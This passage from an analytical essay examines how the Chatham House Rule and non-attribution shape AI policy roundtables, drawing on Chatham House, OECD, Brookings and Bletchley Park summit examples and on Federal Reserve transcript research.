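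Both were pleased with the workshop, but organisers usually quote satisfied people in their news releases. Their remarks are good evidence that some participants found it useful, but little evidence of what the other 28 thought. A reader could follow up on Jackson's plan by asking him whether AI policy in Jersey had changed. The release doesn't mention the Rule, a funder or any recommendation that the parliamentarians agreed on.

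### A confidential agenda on a public website

The conference of 24 February 2026, on economic and technology governance, is almost the reverse case, because the public can read what the organisers wanted people to discuss but not who discussed it. The agenda, Chatham House's *Bridging Two Worlds* (2026), begins with a notice that the event will be held under the Chatham House Rule and that the document "should not be circulated beyond conference participants", but it is available on the institute's own website.

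Publishing it did not break the Rule, because it names no speaker or participant, not even those who gave the two keynotes. The request not to circulate it goes further than the Rule.

The Digital Society Programme organised the day with the institute's Global Economy and Finance Programme. According to the agenda, the Ford Foundation supported the associated research. The organisers aimed to bring together experts on financial governance and experts on digital technology. In a 75-minute session on AI and the global economy, participants were to consider how AI, including systems that act with some autonomy, would affect the economy, whether existing governance could cope, and what new safeguards might be needed. Later sessions covered developing countries' influence over the rules and preparation for future shocks, such as "an AI-enabled global crisis".

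The public event page, Chatham House's *Bridging two worlds* (2026), gives a different condition, that panel events "are held in our Joseph Gaggero Hall and on the record". The page also includes the words "Auto insert on standard events", which suggests that staff use the same text for many events. The agenda's notice is specific to the conference, so the Rule almost certainly applied. But someone who read only the event page could have named a speaker in an article, honestly believing this was allowed.

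The day was to end with a review of its main policy insights and recommendations, so the organisers presumably had material they could have published without naming participants. Chatham House does not appear to have published a summary. The agenda lists good questions, but readers cannot tell from it whether the participants answered them.

### A summary without names

A conference on competition policy in November 2025 was documented much more fully. AI was a minor subject there. The British Institute of International and Comparative Law (BIICL), the media partner, mentioned it as one of several strategic industries in its advance notice, *Competition Policy 2025* (2025), and announced that the Rule would apply. According to Clifford Chance's *Summary of Chatham House Competition Policy Conference 2025* (2026), two keynote speeches were on the record, and the law firm sponsored the conference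 with the economics consultancy Charles River Associates.

Clifford Chance's full account, *Chatham House Competition Policy 2025* (2026), names the two keynote speakers, Sarah Cardell of the UK's Competition and Markets Authority and Dina Kallay of the US Department of Justice. It reports the rest of the day with phrases such as "participants noted" and "one panellist observed". One panellist, for example, thought the main barrier to mergers between defence companies was governments' wish to keep national champions.

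The discussion of semiconductors, on which AI depends, shows how much an anonymous summary can convey. One view is that a country or bloc becomes resilient by having as much of the supply chain as possible on its own territory, which is the thinking behind the EU Chips Act. Another is that it needs only one component that everyone else depends on, because it can then threaten to retaliate if others cut off its supplies. One participant considered the second approach more realistic for most countries and blocs. Readers can weigh that argument without knowing who made it, though they might weigh it differently if they knew it came from a company that makes such a component.

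Reports of agreement are harder to use. Clifford Chance reports that participants were "unanimous" that the cost of living had made essential goods a priority for regulators, and describes a "prevailing view" that competition should remain the main concern of competition policy. Nobody outside the meeting knows how many people held the prevailing view, or whether those who disagreed had the most experience of the subject.

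The Department of Justice published the text of Kallay's speech, so readers can check Clifford Chance's account of it. The firm has the main argument right, that exemptions from competition law should be narrow. But it lists the end of a joint venture between Delta and Aeromexico among the Department of Justice's actions. In *Clearing the Runway for Unfettered Competition in the Airline Industry*, Kallay (2025) says that the Department of Transportation withdrew its approval and the Department of Justice only filed comments in support. The firm also implies that an immunity from competition law enabled an alliance between American Airlines and JetBlue. Kallay says the two airlines copied the design of international alliances that had immunity, but that no such immunity was available to them.

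Kallay may have departed from the prepared text, but probably not on points like these. The mistakes are small, but specialists in competition law made them about a speech that anyone can read. The anonymous parts of the summary probably contain mistakes too. A participant who noticed one could publish a correction, but readers would then have two unattributed accounts and no transcript to check them against.

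Cardell's speech is also easier to check than the panels. Slaughter and May's *CMA’s three-year strategy aims to drive growth and improve household prosperity* reports that Cardell used it to launch the regulator's strategy for 2026 to 2029, published the same day. Readers can therefore compare the five objectives in Clifford Chance's summary with the strategy itself.

### What a reader can check

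| Public trace | Example | What a reader can check | What a reader cannot check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agenda | Conference of February 2026 | The organisers, the planned questions and the stated conditions | What anyone answered, or whether the discussion kept to the plan |
| Summary | Clifford Chance on the competition conference | Speeches with a published text, and factual claims that have other sources | Who made a point, how many agreed and what the writer left out |
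| Acknowledgement | Krasodomski's thanks to the Taskforce | That the author credits a group or a funder | What the group contributed |
| Research paper | Jones on human rights | The argument and its published sources | Which ideas came from a meeting |
| News release | Workshop of January 2025 | Dates, numbers and quotations, by asking the people named | What the other participants thought |

The research paper is the best of these for judging a policy proposal. Jones's has 217 footnotes, many of them to court rulings, UN documents and published research, so readers can assess its argument without relying on the roundtable. The summary is better for finding out what happened at a meeting, but readers have to trust whoever wrote it.

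Each of these accounts comes from an organization with a stake in the meeting. The Geneva Academy hosted the roundtable it described, Google DeepMind helped design the series it wrote about, and Clifford Chance sponsored the competition conference. Chatham House wrote the news release about its own workshop.

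## Does non-attribution improve AI policy dialogue?

Non-attribution probably makes people more willing to disagree. Nobody appears to have tested the Chatham House Rule directly, though, and the best evidence comes from meetings about American interest rates. The answer matters beyond Chatham House because other organisations also hold AI meetings under the Rule. They differ in how much they publish afterwards.

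### The Rule at other AI forums

Two think tanks, the Brookings Institution in Washington and the Centre for European Policy Studies in Brussels, run the Forum for Cooperation on AI. According to Brookings, the forum's dialogues bring together senior officials from Australia, Canada, the EU, Japan, Singapore, the UK and the US and experts from industry, civil society and universities. The 29th dialogue took place in March 2026. Brookings publishes the dates, subjects and short summaries of the dialogues, but not who attended.

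A further dialogue, on 23 July 2026, is documented more fully. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) includes the briefing that participants received beforehand and a summary of the discussion that names no speaker.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) went further. Its Expert Group on AI Futures first met on 13 July 2023, under the Rule. The OECD (2023) then published, presumably with everyone's consent, the names and employers of 54 participants, including people from OpenAI, DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Its summary separated points of agreement, points of disagreement and views raised only by individuals. It listed open-source AI, for example, as a point of disagreement. Some experts valued it as a check on companies restricting access to their models, while others worried about misuse.

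The Open Data Institute (ODI), a British non-profit, held a roundtable under the Rule on 22 October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley Park summit. Academics, policymakers, regulators and civil society groups discussed how governments and companies use data to gain influence. The ODI published its summary online for public comment, but described the participants only by type.

### What officials can say

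Officials normally keep to a position that their government has agreed. In an on-the-record meeting, they can do little more than repeat it, and the other participants could have read it beforehand. Under the Rule, an official can admit that ministers are still arguing, or that an ally's initiative seems to lack substance.

The July 2026 summary contains remarks of this kind. Speakers described China's proposed World AI Cooperation Organization as "more of an optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments. Several participants questioned what Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure supplies of chips and rare earths, had to offer without a public plan. Outsiders cannot know whether officials made any of these remarks, but few officials could have made them under their own names.

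The drawback is that nobody can hold officials to what they say. An official might tell a roundtable that their government would accept compulsory testing of AI models, and companies and campaigners might plan accordingly. If the government then does the opposite, the rule stops anyone who was there from pointing out the contradiction in public.

Defenders of the Rule can reply that a roundtable is for trying out ideas and that commitments should be made elsewhere. After its early dialogues, the Forum for Cooperation on AI published a report in October 2021 with 15 recommendations by four named authors. Readers could challenge those authors, but not the officials who had influenced them. The defenders' argument is good when a government later makes its decision publicly and gives reasons, but poor if the private meeting has already settled the matter.

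The people invited also learn what officials are thinking before anyone else, and can adjust their lobbying. The Forum has held dialogues on AI policy in Africa and Latin America, but none of its seven governments is from either region. A published summary gives absent governments some of the information but no chance to respond.

A list of participants at least lets outsiders see who has this access. Andrea Renda, who helps lead the Forum, also attended the OECD meeting. Rebecca Finlay of the Partnership on AI and Tino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment were there too, and both chaired roundtables at Bletchley less than four months later. Experts can properly attend several meetings on their subject, but outsiders need lists like the OECD's to check whether a small circle has too much influence.

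### Admissions by company staff

Employees of AI companies know things that outsiders don't, such as which safety tests gave unclear results. Participants in the July dialogue complained that they could see little of how leading developers reduce risks internally, beyond what the companies choose to publish. Employees who can speak without being quoted by name might fill some of that gap.

However, outsiders usually cannot check what the employee says, and the employee may offer reassurance as easily as admit a problem. A false reassurance poses very little risk to the company under the Rule, because nobody can publicly attribute it to the company when it turns out to be wrong.

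Non-attribution also makes it harder for readers to judge a claim's credibility. People tend to believe speakers who admit something damaging to themselves more than speakers who boast or attack a competitor. If a summary reports only that "a participant" thought companies were skimping on tests, readers cannot tell whether an employee was admitting it or a rival was alleging it, so an admission loses much of its value as evidence.

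Organisers could describe speakers by broad background. As Kendra Albert points out in a critique of the Rule, this works only when enough people in the room share that background. Participants would also have to agree to it, because the Rule bans revealing affiliations.

A summary can still give readers leads to investigate. In July, one participant mentioned a recent breach at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, that happened while OpenAI researchers were testing unreleased models. Readers can look that up elsewhere. Remarks about what happens inside a company are much harder to follow up without the power to demand its records.

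Companies can also gain credit for consulting people without committing to anything. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft all give unrestricted donations to Brookings, which discloses this and says that donors do not influence its findings. There is no reason to doubt that, but a company can still attend a dialogue, argue against a regulation and then tell the public that it values dialogue. An organiser could make this harder by naming the companies present and asking each for a written position afterwards.

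### Critics and their funders

Civil society groups often depend on the people they criticise. The British government's technology department supported the ODI's work, and policymakers and regulators took part in the roundtable. A charity that hoped for a grant from the department might have welcomed a chance to criticise it without being publicly named.

But the Rule is no protection if the funder or regulator attends the meeting. The charity might be safer publishing an open letter with twenty other groups, or sending its comments through an organiser who removes the names.

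Campaigners and junior researchers may also want people to know what they said. Albert argues that the Rule favours those who do not want attribution over those who would benefit from credit, and that it treats information as sufficient reward for taking part. An official with a secure job loses nothing when a report uses their idea without naming them, but a researcher looking for a job may lose a good deal.

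*On the Chatham House Rule*, a blog post by someone who has attended several events held under the Rule, proposes leaving formal talks outside it unless the speaker objects, and setting aside time at the end for people to waive their anonymity. It also proposes keeping attendance secret only for those who ask. The writer has accidentally broken that part of the Rule many times, once by forwarding an email that showed everyone's address. Secrecy on request seems sensible for most AI meetings, although a person who asks for it when nobody else does may attract more curiosity.

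### Benoît Cœuré's speech

The European Central Bank (ECB) case of May 2015 is harder for defenders of the Rule, because the audience received valuable information. In a London speech about how far interest rates can fall below zero, ECB board member Cœuré mentioned that the bank would buy somewhat more bonds in May and June because markets are quiet in late summer (*How binding is the zero lower bound?*, 2015). The speech moved the euro by more than a cent, according to ForexLive's *EU ombudsman will get answers from ECB on leaked Coeure speech* (2015).

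The bank had meant to publish the text that evening but did not do so until the next morning. In a letter to the EU's ombudsman, the ECB (2015) blamed an "internal procedural error". Its president, Mario Draghi, added that public figures already showed the faster buying. They showed purchases of €13.7 billion in each of the two most recent weeks, up from €10 billion the week before. But a trader could not have learned from those figures that the increase was deliberate or would continue into June. The euro would hardly have moved if the speech had contained nothing new.

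The Rule did not cause the delay, but it did not help the people who were absent. Listeners could have published the news without naming Cœuré, but they had no obligation to, and publishing it would have ended their own advantage.

Much the same could happen with unpublished facts about AI systems. Suppose a developer's employee tells a roundtable that an unreleased model is far better at breaking into computer networks than the public knows. Investors at the meeting could trade on this, rivals could change their plans, and officials could start protecting their own countries' systems. Everyone else would have to wait for the information, and at a hospital with weak security, the delay could harm patients as well as cost money.

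If a fact about a dangerous capability is safe to publish, the developer should publish it no later than it tells the roundtable. If the details would help attackers, the Rule offers too little protection, because it lets everyone present repeat them. Participants in the July dialogue suggested separating what developers should tell the public from what they should tell only official institutions and evaluators. A roundtable does not belong to either group. It is a good place to discuss how to respond to a dangerous capability, but developers should not use it to reveal one.

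### Evidence from the Federal Reserve

Most of these arguments assume that people speak more freely when nobody will attribute their words to them. An accident at the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, allowed researchers to test this. Its rate-setting committee had taped its meetings since the 1970s to help staff write the minutes, and members believed that staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993 most of them learned that typed transcripts had survived. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts after a five-year delay, and later extended the policy to new ones.

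Before then, Meade and Stasavage explain, the public received only short accounts of the discussion that did not attribute remarks. These accounts were close to a summary under the Rule, so the change was roughly from non-attribution to delayed attribution.

Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, recorded whether each member spoke against the interest rate that the chairman, Alan Greenspan, proposed at meetings from 1989 to 1997. Members were less likely to voice disagreement after the change, even allowing for economic conditions. Their voting stayed the same, which is what one would expect if the transcripts made the difference, because the Fed had always published votes.

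The committee's discussions had contained a lot of disagreement that could be lost. Meade's earlier paper *The FOMC* put formal dissent at 7.5% of votes, but disagreement in discussions of the short-term interest rate at about 30%.

Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, studied the same years with software that counts words and sorts speech by topic. They followed the 19 people who were members when the news broke, and separated the two main parts of each meeting. Members prepare in advance for the discussion of the economy, but in the discussion of interest rates they have to respond to the chairman and each other.

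| Average change per member after 1993 | Discussion of the economy | Discussion of interest rates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Words spoken | Up about 10% (weak evidence) | Up 30% |
| Separate statements | No clear change | Down 16% |
| Questions asked | No clear change | Down 29% |
| Numbers cited | Up 53% | Up 45% |

Members seem to have replaced some of their conversation with prepared speeches. But other things also changed in the 1990s, and the Fed began lightly editing its transcripts, which may have removed some short interjections.

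Hansen and colleagues therefore compared newcomers with veterans. Newcomers have more reason to worry about how outsiders judge them, and the comparison cancels out anything that affected the whole committee at once. Relative to a colleague with 20 more years at the Fed, a newcomer cut questions about interest rates by around half of the committee's earlier average, and statements by a third. Newcomers also became less likely to dissent. These effects disappeared when the researchers treated 1990 as the date of the change.

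The same newcomers came better prepared, citing more economic data and raising a wider range of topics. The topics they raised also better predicted what other members, including Greenspan, discussed later. Hansen and colleagues conclude that the benefit of extra preparation was at least as large as the harm from conformity. They do not claim that monetary policy improved. Their measure of influence is also indirect, because it does not distinguish a newcomer who persuades the chairman from one who correctly guesses what he will discuss next.

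Gardner and Woolley (2017), in *Enhancing the Fed's transparency didn't hurt its deliberations*, doubt that publication did much harm. They counted sentences containing words associated with reasoning in every transcript from 1978 to 2007. The share rose from 14.3% before the change to 18.6% after it, but the rise had begun when Greenspan became chairman in 1987. After controlling for the chairman and other factors, they found that publication had no significant effect. They also object that the fall in disagreement Meade and Stasavage found was small and occurred while more moderate members were joining.

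The objection about new members applies less to the study by Hansen and colleagues, which followed the same people throughout. Counting reasoning words is a poor test of candour, because a speaker can give many reasons and still leave out their real doubts. On balance, the transcripts probably made members more cautious, especially newer ones, and also led them to prepare better.

Some disagreement may have moved elsewhere. Calomiris (2020) argues that the Fed's Washington governors negotiate embarrassing disagreements outside the meeting. They cast 204 dissenting votes in the 37 years before 1994, but only 4 of the 76 cast between 1994 and 2013. Votes were public throughout, so the transcripts may not explain the drop, but if an AI roundtable is put on the record, some of the frank conversation will probably move outside the room.

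### From interest rates to a roundtable

Academic work on the Rule itself has relied on interviews, including one with a member of Chatham House's staff. Interviews can show why organisers value the Rule, but not whether people would have said less without it. To find that out, someone would have to randomly assign similar meetings to run with or without the Rule, then compare what people disclosed. Organisers who hold regular dialogues could do this fairly easily.

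Until they do, the Fed results need adjusting for AI roundtables. Committee members must attend, speak and reach a decision eight times a year. A company researcher invited to a roundtable can decline or say nothing, so attribution would probably silence more people there than it did at the Fed. The researcher's employer may also punish an unwelcome admission, so a five-year delay might not be enough protection.

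The gain from better preparation may carry over less well. Fed members had weeks to gather data before each meeting, and staff to help them. Someone attending a single two-hour roundtable has less reason to prepare, with or without a transcript. But when speakers do bring prepared remarks, putting those on the record would do little harm.

An AI meeting could put companies' opening statements on the record and hold the discussion under the Rule. Companies would then have to stand by their opening statements, and their staff could still answer awkward questions without attribution. The Bank of England already divides its rate-setting meetings in a similar way. According to Hansen and colleagues, its rate-setters debate freely on the first day and mostly read from scripts on the second, and in 2015 the Bank committed to publishing transcripts of only the second day, after an eight-year delay.

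### The Bletchley summaries

The Bletchley Park summit used another compromise. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), published on the summit's first day, covers that day's eight roundtables. It names each chair but attributes no point to any speaker, and it does not mention the Rule. The chairs included Josephine Teo, a Singaporean minister, and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

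Naming the chair gives readers someone to ask whether an account is fair. But the government had discussed the points with the chairs and did not say that the other participants had approved them, so a chair's support for a summary does not show that the others agreed with it.

This matters most for the boldest points. Teo's roundtable on loss of control raised the possibility of restricting some development of the most advanced AI, or "potentially even a pause". It would have been important news if a leading developer had accepted that idea, but hardly surprising if only a campaigner had suggested it. Readers cannot tell which of these happened, if either did.

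The roundtable on developers' responsibilities, which the British technology secretary Michelle Donelan chaired, has a similar problem. According to its summary, companies were making "significant progress" on their safety policies but had to improve them within "months, not years". The praise would be more credible from independent researchers than from the companies. The deadline is not tied to any particular company, so nobody could later accuse one of breaking its word.

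The OECD's way of sorting points would have at least shown readers whether the pause was a shared view or one person's suggestion. The British government published within hours, so people outside didn't fall far behind, but participants had little time to correct mistakes. An organiser could publish a chair's summary the same day and add corrections, a list of participants and any signed statements a week later.
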